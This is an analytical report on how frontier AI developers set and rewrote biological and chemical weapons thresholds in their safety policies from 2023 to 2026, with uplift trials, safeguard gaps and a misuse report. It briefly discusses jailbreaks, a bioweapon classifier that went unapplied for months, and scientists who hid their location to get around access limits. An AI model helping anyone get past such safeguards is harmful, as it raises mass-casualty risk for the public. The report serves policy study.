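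OpenAI was the first to publish a graded threshold for CBRN weapons, but it published three others on the same day, and nothing suggests that it ranked CBRN highest. The framework and OpenAI's update for the British summit list the four risks in the same order, with cybersecurity first and CBRN second. The announcement of the Preparedness team and Madry's Senate statement put persuasion first and CBRN third. The order probably meant little, since it varied between documents published within two months of each other.

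Outsiders who wrote to OpenAI at the time were more worried about persuasion. The company offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best ideas about how someone might misuse its models, and received hundreds of entries. About 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, and none of the nine winning entries that OpenAI listed was about biological weapons. The contest asked for less obvious dangers, so entrants had a reason to avoid biological weapons, the best-known one.

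Google DeepMind's first framework had no chemical threshold. It listed its risk domains alphabetically, so biosecurity's second place does not indicate its priority.

Autonomy is the only danger that had its own threshold in all three companies' first frameworks. This fits what is known about the companies' advisers, since ARC Evals specialised in autonomy and had tests to offer. Biology was probably the first danger that a company hired specialists to investigate, and it was later the first that led Anthropic to switch on its ASL-3 protections.

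### The reasons the companies gave

In a July 2023 post on its work with biosecurity experts, Anthropic explained that it had chosen biology partly as a "test project". It wanted a method of expert testing that it could repeat in many fields, and it expected the method to help with dangers that seemed further off, such as models that deceive people. In each case, Anthropic would decide what a model should not be able to do, measure whether it could, and build protections.

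The post also gave a political reason. Governments already understood national security threats and had experts who could help build threat models and tests, so companies and officials could work together from the start. Anthropic was setting up a process for reporting dangers to them and wanted impartial third parties to run such tests in future.

Its remaining reason was urgency, since the testing had led Anthropic to expect serious biological risk within two to three years. This is the only reason that concerns the danger of biology, as the others would apply to any field where officials had long experience, such as nuclear weapons. Together, the reasons explain why a company might begin with biology, but not how much biological help should be too much.

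OpenAI and Google said less about their choices. OpenAI noted that the materials for biological and chemical weapons are relatively easy to get. Google said its preliminary research had found that its four fields were the most likely sources of severe risk. Phuong added that her colleagues had picked dangers they considered "particularly likely and particularly tractable to address", so practicality influenced Google's choice too.

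Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) offered the fullest defence two years later. Anthropic found it striking that every frontier company's safety framework mentioned biological risk, since the models are general-purpose and there are many other threats to consider. It gave two main reasons for the focus on biology. First, a virus can spread far beyond its first target, unlike most weapons. Second, the material obstacles that used to protect people were weakening, because synthetic DNA was getting cheaper and standard kits and equipment were easy to buy. If materials are less of a bottleneck, knowledge matters more, and models can supply it.

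The argument about severity is strong for the worst attacks but weaker for a novice with a known agent. Specialists such as Michael Montague think such a novice is unlikely to cause a global disaster. The argument about materials is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's trial, after which OpenAI reasoned that a lack of laboratory access and skills held attackers back more than a lack of information did. Both companies could be right if laboratory access and skills are becoming easier to get but are still scarce.

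Anthropic also had new evidence from an experiment in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts scored the plans. People with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, did much better and made substantially fewer critical mistakes. RAND's planning experiment had found no such gain, but it used models from 2023 with their safeguards on. Anthropic accepted that a written plan is an imperfect stand-in for an attack.

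In a small laboratory study in 2024, eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some of them with Claude, and Anthropic saw no sign that the model helped. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than critics believe. That may be so, but if novices can manage with the internet alone, the world is more dangerous and AI contributes less to the danger. A study of eight people doing basic tasks cannot settle the question, but the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, which Anthropic helped to sponsor, later also found capable novices and little measurable benefit from AI on its core tasks.

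All this evidence came after the frameworks, so it cannot have persuaded anyone to write a biological threshold in 2023, though it gives Anthropic grounds for keeping one in 2025.

### Did the choice suit the companies?

A sceptic can use the companies' own documents to argue that they acted out of self-interest. In the post explaining its choice of biology, Anthropic also warned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. It suspected that, without new kinds of protection, attackers could extract dangerous biological abilities from altered versions of these models. Its policy two months later required every released form of an ASL-3 model to withstand expert attempts to get dangerous help from it. Anthropic noted that this might be "difficult or impossible" for a model with published weights.

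Such a rule burdens companies that give away their model weights more than those that sell access on their own servers. A company selling access can add filters and monitoring and keep selling, while one that releases weights, as Meta did with Llama, might have to stop releasing them. Anthropic sold access and wanted every frontier developer to adopt policies like its own. Some advocates were already using biological risk to argue for banning powerful open models, and the blogger 1a3orn criticised their thin citations.

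Biology is also a convenient danger for a company to guard against, because few customers need detailed help with pandemic viruses. A strict rule on persuasion, by contrast, would affect marketing, political writing and much else that people pay for. When the danger is misuse, the blame also falls on somebody outside the company. Mowshowitz complained that Google's first framework covered only misuse and postponed dealing with the danger of AI systems acting against people.

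The argument about open models is the most specific of these, but it doesn't explain why companies chose biology. Any dangerous ability is harder to contain once the weights are public, so a company that wanted to make a case against open models could have cited hacking or manipulation instead. The dates don't fit well either, since OpenAI was recruiting people to test for biological risk in August 2022, six months before Meta released the first Llama model.

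Companies with different interests made the same choice. Google had released its open-weight Gemma models three months before its framework appeared. Meta, which had the most to lose from a rule against open weights, tested its Llama 3 models for biological risk, as *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* records. Perhaps Meta only wanted to show that its models were safe, but it evidently thought the question was fair.

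The first frameworks would also have constrained the companies if they had kept to them. Anthropic promised not to train an ASL-3 model until its security could keep out non-state thieves, to arrange its finances so that it could survive a pause, and to have world-class experts spend dozens of hours testing models on each dangerous subject. It expected these to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. Anthropic and OpenAI also set thresholds for autonomy, not only for misuse by outsiders. OpenAI required dependable evidence that a model at the "critical" level would not start dangerous tasks on its own initiative.

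The suspicion is more persuasive about how the companies used biology than about why they chose it. Anthropic said that governments' familiarity with the subject made it a good area for cooperation, and a company that hopes to shape the rules benefits from a subject on which officials will listen. By July 2026, Anthropic was calling its recommendations for the whole industry the "north star" for both its public policy work and its own safeguards. AI assistance with known chemical and biological weapons was at the top of the list. A company can sincerely fear a danger and also benefit when lawmakers fear it, and early drafts of the policies might show which consideration mattered more, but none of the companies has published any.

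## How the thresholds converged and were rewritten from 2024 to 2026

The companies' revisions are public, unlike their early drafts, and Anthropic keeps a log of its changes and the reasons for them. This makes it easier to see why a threshold changed after 2023 than who first set it. By May 2025, the three companies' non-expert thresholds described nearly the same attacker. A year later, Anthropic had rewritten its thresholds again, citing competitors and governments as well as biology.

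### Anthropic describes an attacker

In March 2024, Anthropic applied its 2023 policy to its new Claude 3 models. It ran a trial in which some people planned a biological misuse scenario using only Google, while others also had Claude. Anthropic treated a 25% gain in accuracy as a significant increase in risk. A version of Claude with weakened safeguards gave a small gain, well below that threshold, and Anthropic found such thresholds hard to define.

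Anthropic's policy that took effect on 15 October 2024 replaced the general phrase about catastrophic misuse with a threshold based on whom a model could help. Anthropic would strengthen its safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it. An appendix assumed that such a person had money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. The baseline was what the same person could have done with the online resources available in 2023. Karnofsky's Carnegie primer described a similar attacker but also suggested what probability of success would be too high, which Anthropic's policy did not.

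Anthropic reasoned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this sort of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. This explains why Anthropic worried about novices, but not why it drew the line at an undergraduate degree. In a footnote, Anthropic admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The published sentence summarises a confidential list of particular CBRN abilities that would lead Anthropic to act. Anthropic planned to share the list with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

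Anthropic said more than before about where its priorities came from. It credited commissioned research, unnamed specialists in each field, forecasters, public research, its own discussions, and conversations with other companies through the Forum. The list covers only the choice of which dangers to prioritise, so it does not show that any outsider suggested the wording.

Experience with testing more clearly changed how Anthropic would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. The 2023 policy relied on warning tests that staff wrote in advance. Anthropic now thought that such tests could miss new risks or be far stricter than the danger justified, and its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. It replaced the warning tests with an "affirmative case", a written argument that a model is far enough below a threshold. If staff cannot make that argument, they must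 treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

This change made the policy stricter by putting the burden of proof on the company, which mattered a great deal the following spring. But it also loosened the policy, because it removed the fixed results that outsiders could have held Anthropic to. One critic in the forum discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that "practically nothing is predefined" any longer, including the tests and the response to them, and that Anthropic had substantially changed the threshold for its ASL-3 safeguards without explaining why. The second objection is fair as far as the wording goes, since Anthropic explained the new procedure at length but hardly explained the new attacker.

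Some of the changes also made the staff's work easier. Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval had produced rushed tests. It also dropped a rule that tests must leave a sixfold safety margin, measured in effective computing power, because nobody could estimate the margin confidently. Both reasons are believable. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that some earlier tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as prompting it to reason step by step. It thought the tests had probably underestimated performance only slightly as a result.

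The revision also changed biology's position relative to the other dangers. In 2023 only autonomy had a trigger with a pass mark. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the level of autonomy it had originally described would not need ASL-3 safeguards, and reduced it to a checkpoint that prompts more testing. It placed cyberattacks on a watch list and judged persuasion too poorly understood to include. Only CBRN weapons and automated AI research then had full thresholds.

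### A threshold for state programmes

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic added a separate expert threshold, CBRN-4, and the original threshold became CBRN-3. CBRN-4 covered a model that could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources and its own experts. Anthropic explained that such a model would let people with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists come close to the performance of a world-class state programme. It expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 safeguards, which it had not yet written.

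On the same day, Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to define each new safety level before developing models at the level below. It now thought this added needless complexity, because dangerous capabilities do not emerge in neat groups, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, and thresholds for weapons and for AI research had already proved hard to fit on a single scale. But the change also meant Anthropic no longer had to define ASL-4 at about the time it expected to need ASL-3.

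Anthropic revised its policy again on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released the first model that needed ASL-3 protections. Its security standard already did not cover the most sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a foreign state. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic argued that the CBRN-3 danger comes from many people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak that anyone could use than through theft. Because few employees could steal the weights, Anthropic thought they hardly affected the risk.

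That reasoning is weaker than Anthropic's case for the new testing rules. One employee who stole and published the weights would also give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. This may be unlikely, but the harm would not depend on the size of the staff. The timing also suggests that Anthropic was adjusting the standard to match the security it could deliver that month.

### Three companies describe the same novice

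Google DeepMind and OpenAI revised their thresholds within ten weeks of each other. Governments influenced the timing, since the companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind issued the second version of its framework that month, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their own. OpenAI issued its revision in April.

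The Frontier Model Forum collected the wording in its May 2025 brief. The table sets it beside the first versions.

| Company | First version | Wording in force in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Access substantially raises the risk of deliberate catastrophe (2023) | Significant help for people with basic science backgrounds in obtaining, making or using CBRN weapons |
| OpenAI | Meaningfully better help that lets anyone with basic training create a CBRN threat, or an expert create a new one (2023) | Meaningful help that lets novices with a basic technical background create known biological or chemical threats |
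| Google DeepMind | Significant help for a non-expert in developing known biological threats (2024) | Significant help for a low-resourced actor with dual-use laboratory methods, greatly raising the ability to cause mass casualties |

OpenAI's change removed an ambiguity in its "high" level, which had covered both a novice with a known weapon and an expert with a new one. Helping an expert now counted only at "critical", and only if the new threat was highly dangerous. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels and stopped treating help for people with no training, such as the MIT students, as a separate, worse case. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the threshold and persuasion from the framework.

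OpenAI explained that it kept a danger on its main list if it was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. These criteria are close to the ones Karnofsky had published four months earlier. OpenAI may have read his work, or both may have arrived at the same obvious criteria independently. Biological weapons easily meet the criteria, but persuasion does not, because its harms build up gradually and are hard to measure.

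Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction on scope. The first version of its framework named only biological threats, and the second covered all CBRN weapons. The second version also described the attacker by resources instead of expertise and dropped the separate expert level. The Frontier Model Forum lists Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Google, as the members with additional biological thresholds in May 2025. In September 2025 Google revised the level again, to cover people with low to medium resources and the extra harm they could be expected to do in specified scenarios. The companies agreed about biology but still disagreed about much else. Google's September version added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion.

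On 12 May 2025, the Frontier Model Forum described the shared threshold as whether a model can significantly help people with little scientific expertise obtain, make or use biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. Its members and the wider community of specialists fully agreed only that it was important to measure help to low-skilled people, though several members also watched for help to experts.

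The brief recorded an agreement already present in the companies' own documents, so it cannot have caused the convergence. The Forum may still have contributed to it, because Anthropic had named conversations held there among its sources seven months earlier. The Forum also held discussions with academics and officials before publishing the brief. It cited Sandbrink's 2023 paper and RAND's planning experiment for similar ideas. The RAND citation is odd, because that experiment had found no measurable help from a model.

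One member's wording is a better clue to borrowing. Microsoft's first level is helping a PhD-level expert with a known threat. The second is helping either an expert with a new threat or a moderately skilled person with a known one. The third is helping either an expert with a highly dangerous new threat or a low-skilled person with a known one. These levels are almost exactly the ones OpenAI published in December 2023, including the unusual combination at the second level, "high". Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, was still using them after OpenAI had dropped them.

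Developers that agree on the general idea can still reach different conclusions about the same model. Anthropic's threshold assumes an attacker with funding and a year, while Google's assumed one with few resources. Amazon required that the model let a non-specialist "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon, and Meta asked whether small groups could carry out laboratory work "consistently". A model that helps one novice in twenty might cross Anthropic's threshold but not Amazon's.

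The Forum also tried to agree on evidence. It recommended that companies judge a model on many tests together, because no single result could be conclusive, and it listed abilities that would be warning signs, including reasoning like an expert scientist, helping someone acquire materials, troubleshooting, and carrying out biological research without supervision. Most of these describe what a model can do by itself, whereas the threshold concerns what a novice can do with the model. Much of the later argument about testing is about this difference.

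### The first models treated as over the line

On 22 May 2025, ten days after the Forum's brief, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. The most important evidence came from the two-day planning trial described earlier. Average scores were 25% for people with only basic internet resources, 42% for those with Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, and 63% for those with Opus 4. Anthropic reported a 1.7-fold gain for Sonnet and a 2.53-fold gain for Opus.

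Anthropic estimated that a fivefold gain would mean significant additional risk and that a gain of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's measured gain was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close, given the uncertainty, to rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3. The groups were small and the averages had margins of error of more than ten points, so the true gain could easily have been above 2.8. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ASL-2 protections.

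Test results drove this decision only because the October 2024 policy had put the burden of proof on the company. If the policy had required stronger safeguards only once a model passed a test, Opus 4 would not have triggered them.

OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as "high" capability in biology and chemistry. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was acting as a precaution. In these first two cases, the companies had no proof that a threshold had been crossed but decided they could no longer rule it out.

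The safeguards took longer to work fully than the announcements suggested. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers meant to block biological weapons requests had not run on conversations with its contractors from May 2025, when it first deployed the safeguards, until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere, according to a summary carried by the brokerage Webull. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, and a novice planning an attack would be unlikely to be among them. Still, a threshold reduces risk only through the protections it triggers, and for eleven months nobody outside the company could have known that part of the protection was missing.

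### What the tests could settle

Critics had objected to the companies' biological tests before either company announced a crossing. In November 2024 the researcher Luca Righetti argued that OpenAI's published results did not clearly establish its claim that o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. In one test, graders had usually preferred the model's long written answers to those of trained experts. This result does not prove that a novice could succeed with the model's help, but it seems to count against the claim that the model adds little.

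In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, raised the broader question of whether the companies' tests measured the risk of biological weapons at all. Models were already scoring close to the maximum on many of the published benchmarks, so developers could not use those benchmarks to tell which model was dangerous. Righetti thought a reassuring claim lacked support, while Epoch AI doubted that high scores established danger, but both held that the scores did not justify the conclusions people drew from them.

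Anthropic has largely conceded this. In February 2026 it wrote that its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the biological risk from a given model was low, but the same tests were not enough to argue strongly that the risk was high. It called this a "zone of ambiguity". Companies have responded by applying the safeguards whenever they are in that zone, which addresses Righetti's worry better than Epoch AI's. This protects the public against a company's own mistakes, but leaves the company with little evidence to show a government or competitor that doubts the danger.

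Laboratory trials were supposed to provide the missing evidence. The largest, by Hong and colleagues, found little measurable benefit to novices. Anthropic, which supported an extensive laboratory trial, called the results ambiguous and added that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A trial needs months of preparation and analysis, and developers now release new models several times a year.

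The delay makes a trial less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model. A series of trials could still show whether the benefit to novices is growing and whether scores on quick tests predict that benefit. A positive result would also remain important, since a later model is unlikely to be less capable, but a negative result would become outdated much sooner.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can ethically run the experiment the threshold describes, because it would end with a novice making a weapon. Practical tests cover only some of the steps, so a developer that wants to say its model is below the threshold can always point to an untested step. Anthropic's October 2024 rule addressed this well by counting untested steps against the company. Anthropic's later thresholds for new weapons make the difficulty worse.

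### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, it gave three reasons: the evidence was ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could easily provide the higher-level safeguards alone. In 2023, Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, its developer could show governments and competitors what the model could do and persuade them to act too. But the evidence was too unclear for that, and governments had moved slowly.

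These reasons concern what happens after a model crosses a threshold, so the wording for non-experts changed little, and it still described an attacker with a basic technical background. But Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the threshold, as OpenAI had done ten months earlier, and limited it to chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". That restored a condition from its 2023 policy, which had covered only catastrophes, and brought the threshold closer to Karnofsky's. Help with a small poisoning, which might have counted under the 2024 wording, no longer does.

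The larger change was to the commitment attached to each threshold. Anthropic now lists what it will do in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another, and says it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the industry column. It argues that a careful company that pauses while others continue may leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace.

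Anthropic's commitments for its own models are close to its recommendations for the industry on known weapons, but the two differ widely on new weapons. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and expects to meet the standard it recommends to others. In March 2025, it expected that a model reaching the new-weapons threshold would need ASL-4 protections against misuse and theft. In 2026, it promised protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It recommends that the industry adopt much stronger security for such models, roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels.

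A critic could call this change convenient, since Anthropic lowered its own obligation for new weapons shortly before its models came close to that threshold. Anthropic says it could have kept the promise by defining ASL-4 so that it was easy to meet, but thought it more honest to say that it could not guarantee the stronger version. Both descriptions may be accurate. The if-then rule ARC Evals proposed in 2023 now applies fully to the non-expert threshold and only partly to the expert one. Anthropic also set itself public goals in a separate safety roadmap, but the penalty for missing them is weaker than a delayed release. GovAI notes that, in Anthropic's view, missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company.

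Law had limited influence on the wording. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents, where it applies any specific numbers a statute uses to define catastrophic risk. Its voluntary policy keeps a plain-language meaning of the term.

### Moving the line for new weapons

Anthropic revised the threshold for new weapons again on 26 May 2026. The table sets the three versions side by side.

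| | March 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | A state programme with moderate resources and expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| How much help | Substantial, for example by designing new weapons or removing technical barriers | Significant | The model replaces scarce specialists throughout the process |
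| How bad the weapon is | Not stated | Damage far beyond that of Covid-19 | Damage comparable to or worse than that of Covid-19 |
| Safeguards Anthropic planned for itself | ASL-4, to be defined | At least ASL-3, covering more uses | At least ASL-3, covering more uses |

Anthropic presented the May revision as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, but it also changed how hard the threshold is to reach. The new severity standard makes it easier, since a weapon need only be as bad as Covid-19, but the new standard for how much the model must help makes it considerably harder. The earlier phrase "significantly help" could describe a model that saves an expert team several months. The new wording requires the model to do what would otherwise take one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from designing the agent to deploying it.

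The baseline changed as well. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Like the earlier baselines, this one is fixed, but it gives the comparison group a capable assistant such as GPT-4, which probably makes little difference for a team of PhDs.

The new wording first proved difficult to apply two weeks later, on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had extra safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic treated the model as having the abilities covered by the threshold for known weapons, which its *System Card* (2026) calls CB-1. It judged the model to be below CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, but said this was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

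An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably already crossed CB-1. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, it could give specific information that combined knowledge from different fields and saved even experts substantial time. Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophe from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", because it had added safeguards. It had moved from being unable to rule out a crossing with Opus 4 to thinking one was likely with Mythos Preview.

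Whether Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 depended heavily on the threshold's wording. Anthropic said in June that it thought the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The February wording required significant help to threat actors and a weapon that could be far worse than Covid-19. The June finding meets the first condition, but the system card's summary does not establish whether the second was met. The same finding falls short of the May wording, which required the model to replace experts rather than help them.

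This does not show that Anthropic rewrote the threshold to let a model pass. The May wording identifies the danger more clearly, and a company that wanted to avoid a finding would hardly have described the model's help to attackers so plainly. The consequences for safety were also small in this case, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic was concerned about states that probably maintain weapons programmes, and cites the 2026 threat assessment by American intelligence agencies. Anthropic therefore took strong precautions against the danger that CB-2 describes, while reporting that the model had not reached CB-2.

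The episode weakens the case for thresholds as commitments. An outsider reading the May policy could not have predicted that a model below CB-2 would lose nearly all its biological uses. Anthropic decided that on its own judgment and could reverse it the same way. The pattern was the same in August, when Anthropic still did not say that its models could replace scarce specialists. According to Webull, Anthropic rated the risk from both known and new weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about new ones.

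### When the users are scientists

The non-expert scenario lacked evidence of real users until September 2026, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. The report contains five cases in which people used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic said it knew of no private company that had published such evidence before.

None of the five cases involved a novice. Anthropic described the users as "working scientists", several with links to state-supported or military research, and did not claim that they intended harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries. The users had concealed where they were or what their work was for, because Anthropic does not offer Claude in their regions. Anthropic banned the accounts it found. In at least one case, the users could turn to another developer's more permissive model when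 Claude refused.

The cases show a mismatch between the threshold and the danger. Anthropic had built its biological classifier around the non-expert threshold, to stop novices from obtaining information that would help them make known weapons. In the two cases that concerned toxins, the users were researchers studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. The classifier was not built to cover them, so their work went ahead almost unimpeded, and Anthropic said "this was by design".

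Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's objection that written advice cannot supply practical skill is also less reassuring about scientists, because it concerns people who lack that skill. These researchers already had training and colleagues, and there was evidence that some had access to suitable laboratories. Claude could speed up their work, and a research group that saves months on analysis and planning benefits even if the model never teaches anyone to handle a culture.

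The help in these cases was often modest. In one, Anthropic estimated that Claude had provided mainly clerical help with analysis and study planning, because Anthropic's safeguards had limited the researcher to its weakest models. No biological case involved a Fable or Mythos model. The cases therefore show that skilled users are interested in using frontier models for sensitive work, but not how much the strongest models would help them.

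These cases also don't show that concern about novices is unfounded. Anthropic chose its most notable ones, and a scientist working for weeks on a sensitive project leaves more to notice than a novice who asks a few questions and is refused. The safeguards may also have deterred novices. In a review of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It was looking for institutions, so it would not have found an amateur working alone.

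The cases raise more doubt about whether a threshold plus a filter can deal with expert users. Anthropic notes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, while capable ones present their work as ordinary research. Some researchers may not know what their work is for, as happened to thousands of scientists in the Soviet weapons programme. A filter that blocked everything such people might ask would also block vaccine developers. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, where access would depend on who is asking instead of what they ask.
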